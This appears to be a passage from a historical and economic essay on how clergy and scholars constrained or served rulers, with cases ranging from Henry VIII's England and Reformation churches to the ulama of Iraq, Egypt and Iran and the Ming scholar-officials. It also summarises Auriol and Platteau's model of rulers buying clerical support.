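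On 15 May 1532 Convocation gave up its right to make church law without the king. Only seven bishops attended and only three of them fully agreed, according to the reference entry *submission of the clergy*. Thomas More resigned as lord chancellor the next day. Parliament made the surrender law in the *Submission of the Clergy Act 1533*. Convocation could now meet only when the king summoned it, and clergy who made rules without his licence risked fines and prison. Parliament went much further in 1534 with *The Act of Supremacy* (University of Oregon text), which made Henry the "only supreme head in earth of the Church of England" and gave him power to correct "errors, heresies" and abuses. Because the king now had the last word on what counted as heresy, he held interpretive authority as well as the power to command, a combination Weber called caesaropapism.

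The bishops and abbots could have blocked these laws, since they had a majority in the House of Lords. But they owed their posts to the Crown, as Internet Shakespeare Editions' *Crown v. church* points out, and many members of the Commons hoped to acquire church land. John Fisher, the bishop of Rochester, refused to accept the supremacy, and Henry had him and More beheaded in 1535. In 1538 Pope Paul III excommunicated Henry and declared him deposed. Neither the emperor nor the king of France invaded, so the sentence had no more effect than Gregory VII's had in 1080.

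The monasteries still had resources of their own. England had nearly 900 religious houses, with some 12,000 members. The houses owned about a quarter of the country's landed wealth and appointed the priests of about two-fifths of its parishes. In 1536 Parliament gave Henry the houses with incomes under £200 a year. That autumn some 30,000 people in the north joined a rising, the Pilgrimage of Grace, and demanded that he restore the houses. Henry promised concessions, and the rebels went home. He later executed their leaders. A second act followed in 1539, and by 1541 no monasteries were left. The abbots lost their seats in the House of Lords, where laymen now had the majority.

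Henry sold much of the land to pay for his wars in the 1540s. This cost the Crown a regular income, but it gave the buyers a reason to defend what he had done. When his Catholic daughter Mary I restored the pope's authority in 1554, she had to let the buyers keep their estates.

England fits the theory of competing suppliers only loosely. Henry kept most Catholic doctrine and burned Protestants, so he was making the existing church serve him rather than seeking approval from a rival one. He used the Bible in the same way. In 1538 his government ordered every parish to provide one in English, and the title page of the 1539 edition showed Henry handing out the word of God to a grateful people. By 1543 he disliked how people were using it, and Parliament barred most women, apprentices, servants and labourers from reading it at all.

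### Readers and organised churches

German peasants had already learned that a new reading of scripture could do little by itself. In March 1525 rebels in Swabia published the Twelve Articles, which claimed for every congregation the right to choose and dismiss its own pastor and rejected serfdom because Christ had redeemed everyone. They offered to drop any article shown to contradict scripture. Cheap print had made this sort of public argument about an authoritative text possible, and printers quickly spread the articles across southern Germany. But Luther, whose arguments the peasants thought they were using, urged the princes to kill them. The rebels fought in separate regional bands, and the lords' armies defeated them one after another in a war that killed perhaps 100,000 people.

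After that, Lutheran princes took charge of their churches. From 1527 the Elector of Saxony sent commissioners to inspect parishes and examine pastors, and other rulers copied him. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Far more people could now read the Bible and argue about it. But the prince usually paid the pastor and supervised his appointment, and the pastor no longer had a pope outside the territory to appeal to. In much of Lutheran Germany, fewer organised bodies could resist a ruler, even though more people were interpreting scripture.

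Jean Calvin, the reformer of Geneva, told private people to obey even a wicked king, but he wrote that magistrates appointed to restrain kings had a duty to do so. After Catholics killed thousands of French Protestants in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, Calvin's successor Theodore Beza argued that these lesser magistrates could resist a tyrant by force. The Lutheran pastors of Magdeburg had made a similar case in 1550, when the emperor threatened their city. The Calvinists' more distinctive advantage was their organisation. Pastors and lay elders governed each congregation and sent delegates to regional and national synods. The French churches held their first national synod in Paris in 1559, under a king who burned Protestants. Such a church had no head whom a king could bribe or replace, as a centralised clergy did, but its members could still make decisions together.

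In Scotland the reformed church became a check on the king. The Scottish parliament broke with Rome in 1560 against the wishes of its Catholic queen, and the new church set up its own General Assembly. In 1596 the minister Andrew Melville told James VI that Scotland had two kings and two kingdoms, and that in Christ's kingdom James was only a member. James worked for years to bring the church under bishops he chose. In 1637 his son Charles I imposed a new prayer book. Opponents drew up the National Covenant, a pledge to defend the Scottish church, and ministers had their congregations swear to it, so each parish knew the others were doing the same. The General Assembly abolished the bishops in 1638. Charles sent armies against the Scots and lost, and the cost forced him to recall the English Parliament, which he had ruled without for eleven years.

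The Dutch Calvinist church was a check on the Habsburg king Philip II and later depended on the governments that replaced him. The Habsburgs, who ruled the Low Countries, burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, according to Rubin. Calvinist exiles organised a network of congregations at a synod in Emden in 1571, which gave the revolt against Philip some of its most committed supporters. In 1581 the States General, the assembly of the rebel provinces, renounced Philip on the ground that God had made princes for their subjects and not subjects for their princes. Rubin says William of Orange, who led the revolt, co-opted the new religion. Once the provinces had won, their governments paid the ministers out of old church property and kept a say in appointing them.

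All these churches had military backing. Scottish nobles and an English army made the break of 1560 possible, and Dutch towns had walls and money. The French Protestants show how much military protection mattered. The Edict of Nantes let them keep garrisons in fortified towns from 1598, and while they had them the Crown had to negotiate. Louis XIII took La Rochelle, the strongest of these towns, in 1628 and ended the Protestants' military privileges the next year. They kept their Bibles and ministers, but when Louis XIV outlawed their church in 1685 they could do little except convert, hide or leave.

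## Muslim scholars and the rulers of Egypt, Iraq and Iran

The ulama were Muslim scholars of religion and law. They never held fortified towns, as the French Protestants had, and no pope or synod could speak for them. A man became a scholar by studying under recognised teachers and earning enough trust that people brought him their questions. A mufti answered with a fatwa, an opinion on a point of Islamic law that generally bound no one and that another mufti could contradict. A qadi, or judge, gave rulings that people had to obey, but the ruler appointed him.

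The ulama were therefore a decentralised clergy, whose members each decided for themselves. The economists Auriol and Platteau (2016), in *Religious Co-option in Autocracy*, trace this to the beginnings of Islam. Early Christians built a church to defend themselves against a state that oppressed them, but Muhammad governed Medina himself, so his followers did not need one. Many early scholars lived from trade or family property. Later scholars depended more on endowments, lands or buildings whose income a donor had permanently dedicated to a mosque, school or shrine.

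### The mihna

In 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun, whose empire reached from North Africa to Central Asia, ordered his officials to question judges and scholars and require them to say that God had created the Quran. Many of these men believed that the Quran was God's own uncreated speech. Al-Ma'mun thought this belief set a second eternal thing beside God. He died the same year, but his successors al-Mu'tasim and al-Wathiq continued the interrogations, known as the mihna, or test.

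Historians have attributed the policy to the caliph's links to rationalist theologians or to his sympathy for the family of Ali, whom Shiites regard as Muhammad's rightful successor. In *Al-Maʾmūn, the Inquisition, and the Quest for Caliphal Authority*, Nawas argues instead that al-Ma'mun wanted to assert the caliph's authority over religion. Michael Cook, who wrote the foreword, finds this more convincing than the alternatives, but does not think it explains why al-Ma'mun tolerated the scholars for two decades first. The locations of the interrogations support Nawas. In *The Inquisition outside Baghdad*, Melchert (2021) found prosecutions in Basra, Kufa, Damascus and old Cairo, where experts in law based on hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, had been established longest. He found none in Khurasan, in the north-east, which became an important centre of such scholarship only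 in al-Ma'mun's lifetime.

Al-Ma'mun's letter to Egypt ordered the governor to examine judges, court witnesses, jurists and hadith scholars. Those who refused would lose their posts, or their permission to teach and give opinions. In Basra, officials whipped Abbas al-Anbari until he agreed, and Ali ibn al-Madini, who was watching, agreed before anyone touched him. The Syrian scholar Abu Mushir gave in only when the executioner's mat appeared. Al-Ma'mun imprisoned him anyway, so that he could not go home and say that he had spoken only from fear. In Kufa, the elderly Abu Nu'aym cut off a button, held it up and told the governor that his neck was worth less to him than the button.

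Ahmad ibn Hanbal, a hadith scholar in Baghdad, also refused. Guards were taking him to al-Ma'mun in chains when the caliph died. The next caliph, al-Mu'tasim, kept him in prison and made him debate court theologians. Ibn Hanbal kept asking them to show him their doctrine in the Quran or the hadith. Al-Mu'tasim eventually had him flogged, then let him go home. Ibn Hanbal's admirers wrote most of the surviving accounts, but a few hostile writers say he gave in during the flogging.

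The mihna failed partly because the scholars had no organisation that could surrender for all of them. When a few English bishops submitted to Henry VIII in 1532, they bound the whole clergy. Al-Ma'mun and his successors had to force scholars to submit one at a time, city by city, and a scholar who gave in bound nobody else. His submission might not bind him either, because the Quran excuses believers who deny their faith under compulsion. Ibn Hanbal used that verse to excuse Abbas al-Anbari, but not Ali ibn al-Madini. A scholar could therefore profess the caliph's doctrine and keep much of his reputation, since few people believed he meant it.

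Ibn Hanbal's way of arguing also gave the caliph no special standing. If the answer had to come from a text, men who had spent their lives memorising and assessing hadith were better judges of it than a ruler. The caliphs could have challenged this only by out-arguing the scholars, and when they resorted to flogging instead, they appeared to have lost the argument.

The mihna also seems to have lapsed whenever a caliph died. In Isfahan, officials were about to expel the jurist Bakkar ibn al-Hasan when news came that the caliph al-Wathiq was dead. The guards left Bakkar's house, and women and children repeated a vulgar rhyme about the judge who had prosecuted him. The next caliph, al-Mutawakkil, abolished the mihna in stages between 847 and 852. Melchert writes that most historians agree its main result was to discredit the caliphs' claim to define correct belief. Ibn Hanbal became the leading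 authority on correct belief for a time, and one of the four Sunni schools of law bears his name. Al-Mutawakkil tried to reward him with money, but he refused it and quarrelled with his sons because they accepted.

The scholars were divided and could be cruel. In Egypt, followers of the jurist al-Shafi'i reportedly denounced their rival al-Buwayti to the authorities, and he died in a Baghdad prison. In Qayrawan, in what is now Tunisia, the local ruler's brother ran an inquisition of his own and put the jurist Sahnun under house arrest. Sahnun later became judge there and had the man who had sentenced him flogged repeatedly, officially over money, until he fell ill and died in prison.

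In *The Caliphs, the ʿUlamāʾ, and the Law*, Zaman (1997) disputes the usual view that the mihna separated religion from politics. He argues that the early Abbasid caliphs generally worked with the scholars, and that after the mihna ended, caliphs still took part in religious life and commented on obscure points of law. In the 750s the courtier Ibn al-Muqaffa' advised the caliph al-Mansur to issue a single legal code and make the scholars his functionaries. According to later reports, al-Mansur instead asked the jurist Malik ibn Anas to let him impose Malik's law book on the empire, and Malik replied that legal practice already differed too much from region to region. The story may have been invented to honour Malik, but Zaman takes its moral to be that not even a famous scholar could make his opinions law for everyone.

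The two views can be reconciled. A caliph could still offer a legal opinion after 852, but he could no longer expect scholars to accept it just because he was caliph. Scholars controlled the interpretation of the law, but caliphs still chose judges. Melchert's earlier article *Religious Policies of the Caliphs from al-Mutawakkil to al-Muqtadir* (1996) notes that the ninth-century caliphs appointed the judges of Iraq, Syria, Egypt and Fars in southern Iran. Rulers therefore still controlled many of the best jobs open to scholars.

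### Egypt's head judges and the Nile

The head judge of medieval Egypt was the country's highest religious authority, but the sultan appointed him and could dismiss him at will, so he seems a weak check on the sultan. The economist Eric Chaney asked in *Revolt on the Nile* (2013) whether the judge became harder to dismiss when Egyptians were likely to revolt.

Egypt's harvest depended on the height of the Nile's summer flood. A low flood left fields dry, and a very high one broke dykes and delayed sowing. Officials measured the flood every year on a stone gauge near Cairo, and chroniclers recorded when judges took and left office. Chaney matched the flood records to the judges' terms, with a baseline period from 1169, when Saladin came to power in Egypt, to 1425. The flood's height depended mostly on rain in the Ethiopian highlands, so political trouble in Cairo could not have affected it.

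In years of abnormal floods, sultans dismissed the head judge about half as often as in other years and devoted relatively more resources to religious buildings. Chaney argues that the judge could have coordinated a revolt, and that hunger made people more willing to join one. The sultan therefore had good reason to keep him content until the danger passed, even if the judge never made a threat.

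A judge's popular following, rather than his office, seems to have protected him in years of abnormal floods. Chaney tests several other explanations. Hunger might have made Egyptians more devout, and sultans might have spared the judge to please them. But references to social unrest increased in those years, while Chaney's proxy for popular religiosity did not. Sultans might also have been too busy with famine to change officials, or have wanted experienced men in the courts. Either should have made every judge safer, but Chaney found no such effect for judges without a popular following.

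This evidence is indirect. Chaney shows that judges kept their posts, but not that a sultan changed a policy, such as lowering a tax, because a judge objected to it. The judge's advantage was also temporary, because the sultan could dismiss him once the river had returned to normal.

Chaney points out that rulers seldom tried to avoid this problem by appointing only servile judges, because such judges could not hold popular support. As in the salt kingdom, approval that a ruler could get just by asking was of little use to him. But a judge with enough of a following to calm a crowd for the sultan might also be able to stir one up. Auriol and Platteau recognise the same limit in bargaining with a church. A ruler would like its head to be friendly, but someone from the ruler's inner circle might lack the credibility to legitimate him.

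Scholars who kept some credibility could still be very useful to rulers. Under the Mamluks, the military rulers of Egypt from 1250 to 1517, judges commonly worked in the sultan's private secretariat, his treasury and the army's offices, and some became viziers. The historians whom Auriol and Platteau cite say that these scholars could always find a legal justification for what the ruler wanted. Jurists also taught that even a tyrant was better than civil war. The sultans and judges Chaney studied lived largely under Mamluk rule. The head judges probably served the sultans in most years and gained some power over them in bad ones.

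### What it costs to buy a clergy

Auriol and Platteau use a model to explain why a ruler might buy most of a clergy but not all of it. Suppose a ruler wants five clerics to endorse a reform they dislike, such as moving divorce cases from religious to state courts. To make up for lost reputation and bad conscience, they would need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 coins respectively. If they belong to a church, the ruler can give its head 20 coins, and the head can pay each cleric exactly the amount he needs. Without a church, the ruler makes everyone the same offer, which has to satisfy the strictest cleric he wants to win over. Winning over all five then takes 10 coins each, or 50. If he leaves out the strictest, the cost appears to be 4 coins each, or 16.

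Auriol and Platteau's model assumes that the ruler offers every cleric the same payment. He knows how strictness varies among the clerics but not how strict any particular one is, so tailoring the payments would be prohibitively expensive. A church's head has trained and supervised his priests, and Catholic priests have also confessed their doubts, so he knows how much to pay each one. A sultan with good informers could also tailor his bribes, and he would then pay less than 50.

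In the model, the ruler pays only if he stays in power, but a cleric who has supported him suffers the disgrace either way. A cleric's gain from supporting him is

U = pw − θV(α)

Here w is the payment, p is the probability that the ruler survives, and α is the extent of the reform. V(α) measures how offensive the reform is and rises at least in proportion to α. The cleric's strictness, θ, lies between 0 and 1. He supports the ruler if U is not negative.

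The probability of survival equals the share of clerics who support the ruler. If F(θ) is the share whose strictness is θ or less, and θ* is the strictness of a cleric who is just willing to accept, then p = F(θ*) and

F(θ*)w = θ*V(α)

This changes the example slightly. If four of the five clerics support the ruler, he has a four-in-five chance of surviving. The fourth cleric, whose price is 4, will want 5 coins because he has only a four-in-five chance of getting them. The ruler pays the four clerics 20 coins in total if he survives and nothing if he falls, so his expected cost is 16. If all five support him, he is certain to survive, so the totals of 50 and 20 stay the same.

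Suppose the reform is worth 40 coins to a ruler who survives. With a church, he keeps 20 for certain. Without one, he would lose 10 by buying the support of all five clerics. If he buys only four and ignores the strictest, he has a one-in-five chance of being overthrown and keeps 20 coins if he survives, or 16 on average, so he takes that risk. He would buy the fifth cleric's support only if the reform were worth more than 170 coins.

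The ruler also chooses how far to take the reform. In the paper he maximises F(θ*)(G(α) − w), where G(α) is what the reform earns him. (This formula treats w as the whole bill, while the example multiplies it by the number of clerics.) At the best choice,

w / G(α) = (elasticity of G) / (elasticity of V)

An elasticity is the percentage change that follows from a one per cent increase in reform. If that increase raises the ruler's earnings by 0.5 per cent and the clerics' displeasure by 2 per cent, the clerics get a quarter of the earnings. A ruler with plenty of oil gains little from reform, so he does better to avoid it and keep the clergy happy cheaply. Auriol and Platteau see Saudi Arabia this way.

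With a church, the ruler and its head bargain over the proceeds. They choose w and α to maximise

(G(α) − w)^(1−b) × (w − θ'V(α))^b

where b is the head's bargaining power and θ' is his own strictness. The ruler must also pay at least the average cleric's price for every cleric. In the example the average is 4, which gives the total of 20, but this is only a minimum. A strict head in a strong position could hold out for much more, and the two economists place the popes of the Investiture Controversy in this category.

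In a clergy without a head, each cleric's decision depends on what he expects of the others. If they all expect the ruler to fall, none will accept his money, and he falls. *The Explosive Combination of Religious Decentralisation and Autocracy* (Auriol and Platteau, 2017) includes a simpler version with only moderate and radical clerics, and assumes that a cleric unsure of his colleagues needs extra persuasion. The ruler then has to offer twice the minimum needed if the clerics all trusted each other to accept. The ruler can also steal in this version, and theft and reform usually increase together. That may be why opponents of corrupt modernising governments so often reject the modernising too.

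Auriol and Platteau's model predicts that rulers will be more secure if the clergy is centralised. Rulers who have won over the entire clergy will also reform more if it is centralised. A ruler with a decentralised clergy can sometimes reform further, but only without winning over the strictest clerics, which risks revolt. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found that Christian rulers in western Europe reigned longer than Muslim rulers between 800 and 1600, which agrees with the first prediction. But they attribute the difference to the kinds of armies that rulers used. Auriol and Platteau acknowledge that the data cannot establish the cause, and they use their own historical cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

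The model is most useful for showing that a decentralised clergy restrains a ruler through the few clerics he cannot afford to buy off. Those clerics may be blocking reforms that other people badly need. In Iraq, Abd al-Karim Qasim, who took power in 1958, restricted polygamy and gave women equal inheritance. Saddam Hussein also began as a fairly secular ruler. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 radicalised many clerics, he rebuilt Shiite shrines and claimed descent from Ali. In the 1990s he made schoolchildren study the Quran for longer, introduced amputation for theft and forbade women to travel abroad without a male relative. Auriol and Platteau treat this as a ruler giving up reform to keep clerical support. Saddam also killed clerics he could not buy, such as Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr in 1980, but their model leaves out repression.

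### Iran's tobacco protest

Iran's Safavid shahs, who ruled from 1501 to 1722, largely created their own clergy. They converted the country to Shiism, brought in theologians from Arabic-speaking lands and gave them money and posts. The theologians had few local ties and supported the dynasty that paid them. After the dynasty collapsed, armies and tribal leaders plundered or confiscated religious endowments, and many clerics moved to the shrine cities of southern Iraq.

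The Qajar shahs, who consolidated their rule in the 1790s, never recovered control over the Shiite scholars. By then most Shiites accepted that an ordinary believer should follow a living mujtahid, a scholar qualified to reach his own judgments on the law. Believers also paid religious taxes directly to these scholars. The most senior ones often lived in Ottoman Iraq, where the shah could not arrest them. Like the popes, they had money, followers and safety from the ruler, but no one could command all the scholars.

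In 1890 Naser al-Din Shah sold a British businessman, G. F. Talbot, the exclusive right to buy, sell and export Iran's tobacco crop. The shah was to receive £15,000 a year and a quarter of the profits. Growers and merchants would have had to deal with a single foreign company, and the monopoly would also have affected the many Iranians who smoked. Protests spread through the cities in 1891, and clerics, merchants and secular reformers worked together. Auriol and Platteau note that many of the reformers had previously been hostile to the ulama.

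In December a fatwa appeared in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading mujtahid, who lived in Samarra in Iraq. It declared that using tobacco was now equivalent to war against the Hidden Imam, the absent leader whose return Shiites await. Some suspected that merchants had forged it, but Shirazi confirmed the ban. Shops closed and people put away their water pipes, reportedly even in the shah's household. A boycott suited the protest because soldiers could not easily force people to smoke, and anyone walking through a bazaar could see that others were obeying. One prominent cleric in Tehran, Abdullah Behbahani, went on smoking in public, but nobody else was obliged to follow his example.

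The shah first cancelled the monopoly inside Iran but kept the one on exports. In January 1892 he ordered Hasan Ashtiani, a leading cleric in Tehran, to smoke publicly or leave the city. Ashtiani prepared to leave, a crowd marched on the palace, and troops killed several people. The shah then cancelled the whole concession, and Shirazi lifted the ban. Iran had to borrow £500,000 to compensate the company.

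Russia had also opposed the concession, and merchants organised much of the resistance. But merchants and reformers had complained for months before December, and only the fatwa gave nearly every smoker a way to act on their complaint at once. This makes the protest one of the clearest cases of scholars reversing a ruler's policy, and unlike Gregory VII's first sentence against Henry IV, the fatwa worked without an army.

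The clerics later split over the constitution that followed the revolution of 1905 and 1906, and many senior scholars still preferred to keep out of politics when Ruhollah Khomeini argued that a jurist should rule. After Khomeini took power in 1979, the state controlled clerics much more effectively than the shahs had. In 1982 it forced Kazem Shariatmadari, a grand ayatollah who opposed clerical rule, out of public life and had other clerics declare him unfit to lead believers. It later set up a special court for the clergy. From 1997 to 2003 it held Hussein-Ali Montazeri, once Khomeini's chosen successor, under house arrest for criticising the man who became supreme leader instead.

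### Salaries and endowments

The Ottoman sultans had brought their scholars into government long before they conquered Egypt in 1517. They sorted judges and professors into ranks with fixed pay and placed a chief mufti, the sheikh al-Islam, at the top. The sultan could dismiss any of them. Scholars were rewarded with tax-free incomes and the management of endowments that controlled huge areas of land. Established families got their sons into high ranks before they had finished the required studies, while able students without patrons stayed outside the hierarchy. The historian Ira Lapidus, whom Auriol and Platteau quote, concludes that by the eighteenth century the ulama no longer protected people from abuses of power and had become "simply the spokesmen of Ottoman legitimacy".

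Several Ottoman chief muftis issued fatwas approving the removal of sultans, including Ibrahim in 1648 and Selim III in 1807. In both cases soldiers had already revolted and wanted legal approval, much as the German princes had wanted it from Gregory VII. The scholars could also discourage innovation. Some economists think the Ottomans resisted printing for so long because the sultans feared offending the religious authorities who helped to justify their taxes. The first Muslim-run press in Istanbul opened only in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg's, and it printed no religious books at first.

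In Egypt, scholars helped bring to power the ruler who broke their independence. In 1805 Umar Makram, a leading notable of Cairo, and the scholars of al-Azhar, the city's great mosque and college, declared the Ottoman governor deposed and chose an officer, Muhammad Ali, to replace him. A crowd besieged the old governor in the citadel until he left. In 1809 Muhammad Ali exiled Makram, with help from some of Makram's colleagues, and began to tax endowed land. Within five years he had taken over much of that land, and the scholars lost a large part of their income before they had agreed on how to resist.

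Gamal Abdel Nasser and his fellow officers, who seized power in 1952, went further. Their government abolished family endowments that year and put charitable ones under a ministry in 1953. It closed the separate religious courts at the start of 1956. A 1961 law reorganised al-Azhar as a state university with faculties of medicine and engineering, and gave Egypt's president the power to appoint its head, the sheikh of al-Azhar. Al-Azhar grew and its graduates found more kinds of work, but the president now controlled its budget and leadership.

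The effect on al-Azhar's fatwas was soon visible. In 1962 it forbade peace with Israel. In May 1979, two months after President Anwar Sadat signed a peace treaty, its sheikh approved the treaty in a ruling that cited agreements Muhammad had made with Arabian tribes. Egyptians could see that each ruling matched the policy of the president at the time, although a scholar can change his mind for good reasons and peace may well have been the better policy. Auriol and Platteau give a cruder example from 2007. A minibus under police control killed a woman who was trying to stop an arrest, and a few days later the state's grand mufti declared that a driver is not to blame if he kills someone who deliberately stands in his path.

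Sadat controlled al-Azhar but not religious opinion. He had released members of the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood whom Nasser had imprisoned, and let them publish and organise, because he wanted allies against the left. They turned against him over the peace treaty with Israel, and more radical groups denounced him as an illegitimate ruler. In 1981 members of one such group shot him dead at a military parade. Muhammad Abd al-Salam Faraj, an electrician with no standing as a scholar, had written the pamphlet that justified killing rulers like Sadat. Egypt's mufti published a detailed refutation only after the assassination.

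Al-Azhar regained some independence after the 2011 revolution. A 2012 law revived its council of senior scholars and let them choose the next sheikh. In January 2017 President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi proposed that Egypt stop recognising divorces that a husband only pronounces aloud. Such divorces can leave a wife with no proof of her status. Less than two weeks later the council ruled that they were valid.

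## China: scholar-officials under the emperors, clergy and chatbots under the Party

Like the Ottoman sultans, China's emperors ranked and paid their scholars, but they also decided who counted as a scholar. For most of the period between the seventh century and 1905, an ambitious man proved his learning by passing state examinations in the Confucian classics and was rewarded with a government post. These scholar-officials, whom Europeans called mandarins, were the accepted judges of what the classics required of a ruler, even though they worked for him.

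### Examinations, remonstrance and the Censorate

Earlier dynasties had examined only men whom officials nominated. In 622 a Tang edict opened the examinations to most men. The change seems to have caused little controversy, since the histories of the period record bitter quarrels over taxes but none over this. The examinations took about a century to weaken the old aristocratic families, and probably no one in 622 had planned that effect.

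*A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, by the political economists Huang and Yang, describes how the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) chose many of its officials by examination. Candidates sat three written examinations, first in the provinces and then in the capital, and every three years the best 100 to 300 received a degree and a government post. Successful answers were formulaic and had more to do with Confucian orthodoxy than with running a county. At its height in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the examination system supplied 50 to 70 per cent of officials, depending on the year. Most of the others had bought their posts, and only about 1 per cent had inherited them.

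The same classics taught that a minister should correct his ruler. Confucius told a disciple to oppose his lord openly rather than deceive him, and the later philosopher Mencius held that a king who ruined his people no longer deserved the name of king. The first Ming emperor controlled the examination syllabus, and in 1394 he had scholars cut 85 passages from the edition of Mencius that candidates studied. His successors soon restored the full text.

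Remonstrance is criticism of the ruler as a duty of office. Officials usually remonstrated in a memorial, a written statement to the emperor. The Censorate employed about 110 investigating censors to inspect other officials, accuse the corrupt ones and criticise the emperor's own conduct. Supervising secretaries, who worked separately, checked the emperor's edicts and could send back any they thought mistaken. Most of these men were young and of low rank, and the emperor could have any of them dismissed or beaten. Their remonstrance was addressed to the emperor, unlike the instructions that a mujtahid in Samarra could give to every smoker in Iran.

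### The Great Rites dispute

In 1521 the Zhengde emperor died without a son, and his thirteen-year-old cousin became the Jiajing emperor. Yang Tinghe, the senior grand secretary, led the officials who drafted imperial edicts. He wanted the boy to become the adopted son of Zhengde's late father. This would have kept the line of succession unbroken, but the new emperor would have had to call his own dead father his uncle. Both sides had good Confucian reasons. The imperial clan had more than two thousand members, and if a cousin could succeed without adoption, other branches might claim the throne too. The emperor could answer that a son's duty to his parents came before any other.

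The officials did well at first. When the emperor ordered the grand secretaries to support him, they returned his orders unopened. He set a palace examination question on how to honour natural parents, and no candidate dared to contradict Yang. Early in 1522 a fire destroyed buildings next to the palace of Zhengde's mother. The grand secretaries told the emperor that Heaven and his ancestors were displeased. Shaken, he accepted the adoption. Like Henry IV at Canossa, he gave way partly because the people around him, and apparently he himself, believed that the interpreters might be right.

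But Yang was partly responsible for their unity. He threatened to dismiss anyone who disagreed, and he removed several hundred officials in his first year in charge of the new government. Zhang Cong, a new graduate, used the same classics to defend the emperor. He pointed out that in Yang's precedents the earlier emperors had adopted their heirs while still alive, and he argued that rites should express human feeling. Yang had Zhang transferred to Nanjing, about 900 kilometres away.

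In early 1524 the emperor reopened the question. The minister of rites brought him 82 statements of opposition with about 250 signatures, and could name only four officials who supported him. But Yang, who was 64 and tired of the struggle, resigned in March, and the emperor began to replace his opponents. He ignored the usual nominations, made one supporter minister of rites and put others in charge of the Hanlin Academy, whose scholars were the most distinguished examination graduates. The emperor had found his own interpreters, as Henry IV had in 1080.

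On 14 August, 232 officials, about a tenth of the staff of the government offices in Beijing, knelt outside a palace gate and called out the names of past emperors. After four hours they still refused to leave, and some began beating on the doors. The emperor had them arrested. Five days later guards beat 134 of them, and 17 died. The government exiled, demoted or dismissed others. The ceremony that had provoked the protest took place the next day in the form the emperor wanted.

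From then on he made most decisions himself instead of discussing them with the grand secretaries. In 1528 he published an official collection of the arguments for his side and stripped Yang of his titles and pension. The officials had no income or troops to hold out with, and other people had no practical way to join their protest. Iranians could support the tobacco protest by not smoking, but the officials' dispute was over the title of the emperor's father, which ordinary people could hardly boycott.

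### Hai Rui's memorial

Hai Rui failed the higher examinations and entered government at 39 as a minor education official. By 1565 he was a junior secretary in the Ministry of Revenue. The Jiajing emperor had stopped attending court audiences more than twenty years earlier and spent heavily on Taoist rites he hoped would lengthen his life. Hai sent him a memorial accusing him of neglecting his duties and bringing disaster on the country. According to the traditional account, Hai first bought a coffin and said goodbye to his family.

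The emperor had Hai imprisoned, and in 1566 a court sentenced him to death. The emperor died early in 1567, before the sentence was carried out, and his successor's government released Hai.

Hai spent less than a year and a half in prison for the memorial, which changed no policy while the emperor lived. Under the same emperor, 17 officials had died for protesting over a title, yet Hai's execution was delayed. His reputation seems to have protected him, much as a popular following protected head judges in Egypt. He was famously poor and honest, and people had already set up a shrine to him. Executing him for doing his duty would have supported the charges in his memorial.

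It protected him less well against other officials. In 1570, Hai was pressing moneylenders to give back land they had seized from poorer owners. A supervising secretary, one of the officials appointed to correct the emperor, in effect defended the moneylenders' hold on the land by impeaching Hai for breaking procedure, and Hai had to resign.

### The Wanli emperor's heir

The officials' greatest success came under Jiajing's grandson, the Wanli emperor. The dynasty's founder had ordered that the throne pass to the empress's eldest son, but Wanli's empress had no son. His eldest son, Zhu Changluo, was the child of a palace servant. In 1586 Wanli's favourite, Lady Zheng, also had a son, and Wanli promoted her above the servant. Officials concluded that he meant to make the younger boy his heir, and most of them insisted on the elder.

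For fifteen years the emperor refused to decide. In 1591 he promised to name an heir within two years. In 1593 he proposed making all three of his living sons princes and waiting to see if the empress would have a child. The grand secretary Wang Xijue drafted the edict, other officials told him it broke the law, and he apologised to the emperor for missing this. In 1599 the emperor demanded 24 million ounces of silver for the ceremonies, more than the state received in a year in silver and goods. The emperor gave in only in November 1601, after trying at the last minute to postpone the edict again. Lady Zheng's son then stayed in Beijing until 1614, when more protests finally got him sent to the provinces.

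The officials won even though the emperor dismissed and demoted critics throughout the quarrel. This did him little good, because their replacements had learned the same rule from the same books, and he needed officials to draft the edict and conduct the ceremony. His mother, inside the palace, also sided with the officials. When he complained that his eldest son's mother was a mere servant, she reminded him that he was a servant's son himself. She brought together a loose group of officials, Buddhist monks and eunuchs, and the officials might well have lost without her.

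The victory damaged the government. Wanli withdrew from his ministers and left many senior posts empty. Between 1602 and 1615, he did not meet the officials who worked outside the palace. He withheld decisions that only an emperor could make because the officials had refused him their approval. Zhu Changluo succeeded him in 1620 and died within a month.

### Restraint or capture

One reading of these quarrels is that Confucianism did restrain emperors. An emperor claimed to rule by Heaven's mandate and by the example of his ancestors, and scholars were better than he was at saying what either required. On this view, the best evidence is that Wanli, an absolute ruler with every legal means of punishing his critics, could not make his favourite son heir in fifteen years. The fire of 1522 and Hai Rui's survival also suggest that emperors took the doctrine seriously.

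The evidence that officials could check the emperor is strongest for ritual and the succession, where written rules were clear and the emperor needed officials to perform the ceremony. It is weaker for taxes, wars and executions. The dispute of 1524 shows that an emperor could win even on ritual if he was willing to kill opponents and promote scholars who supported him.

Yasheng Huang (2023) argues instead, in *The Exam that Broke Society*, that the examinations drew the country's ablest people into serving the state, at the expense of intellectual autonomy. Preparing for them took years, and many men who failed kept studying the official syllabus to try again. In Europe, similar men might have become canon lawyers, abbots or professors in institutions that a king did not own, but in China the state had already hired them or given them reason to hope it would.

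Huang and Yang tested part of this argument on 12,752 Ming examination candidates. They measured family wealth by the number of a candidate's wives, and political connections by his father's position. At the first two levels, where examiners did not know whose paper they were reading, family background made no statistically significant difference to the results. At the highest level, candidates from wealthier families did worse. Huang and Yang suggest that the examiners may have deliberately discriminated against them, which would have kept power from the people best able to threaten the throne. Without a class whose strength came from land, wealth or inherited office, no elite group had a base independent of the crown.

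The number of wives is a rough guide to wealth, and we can't infer the examiners' intentions from a negative association. Equal treatment in the examination hall also didn't give a farmer's son the same chance as a landlord's, since few farming families could spare a son for years or pay for his books. But Huang and Yang also report that emperors became much less likely to lose their thrones between the seventh and tenth centuries, mainly because members of the elite fought each other less. European kings gained similar security while parliaments were beginning to constrain them, but Chinese emperors gained it without accepting any comparable constraint.

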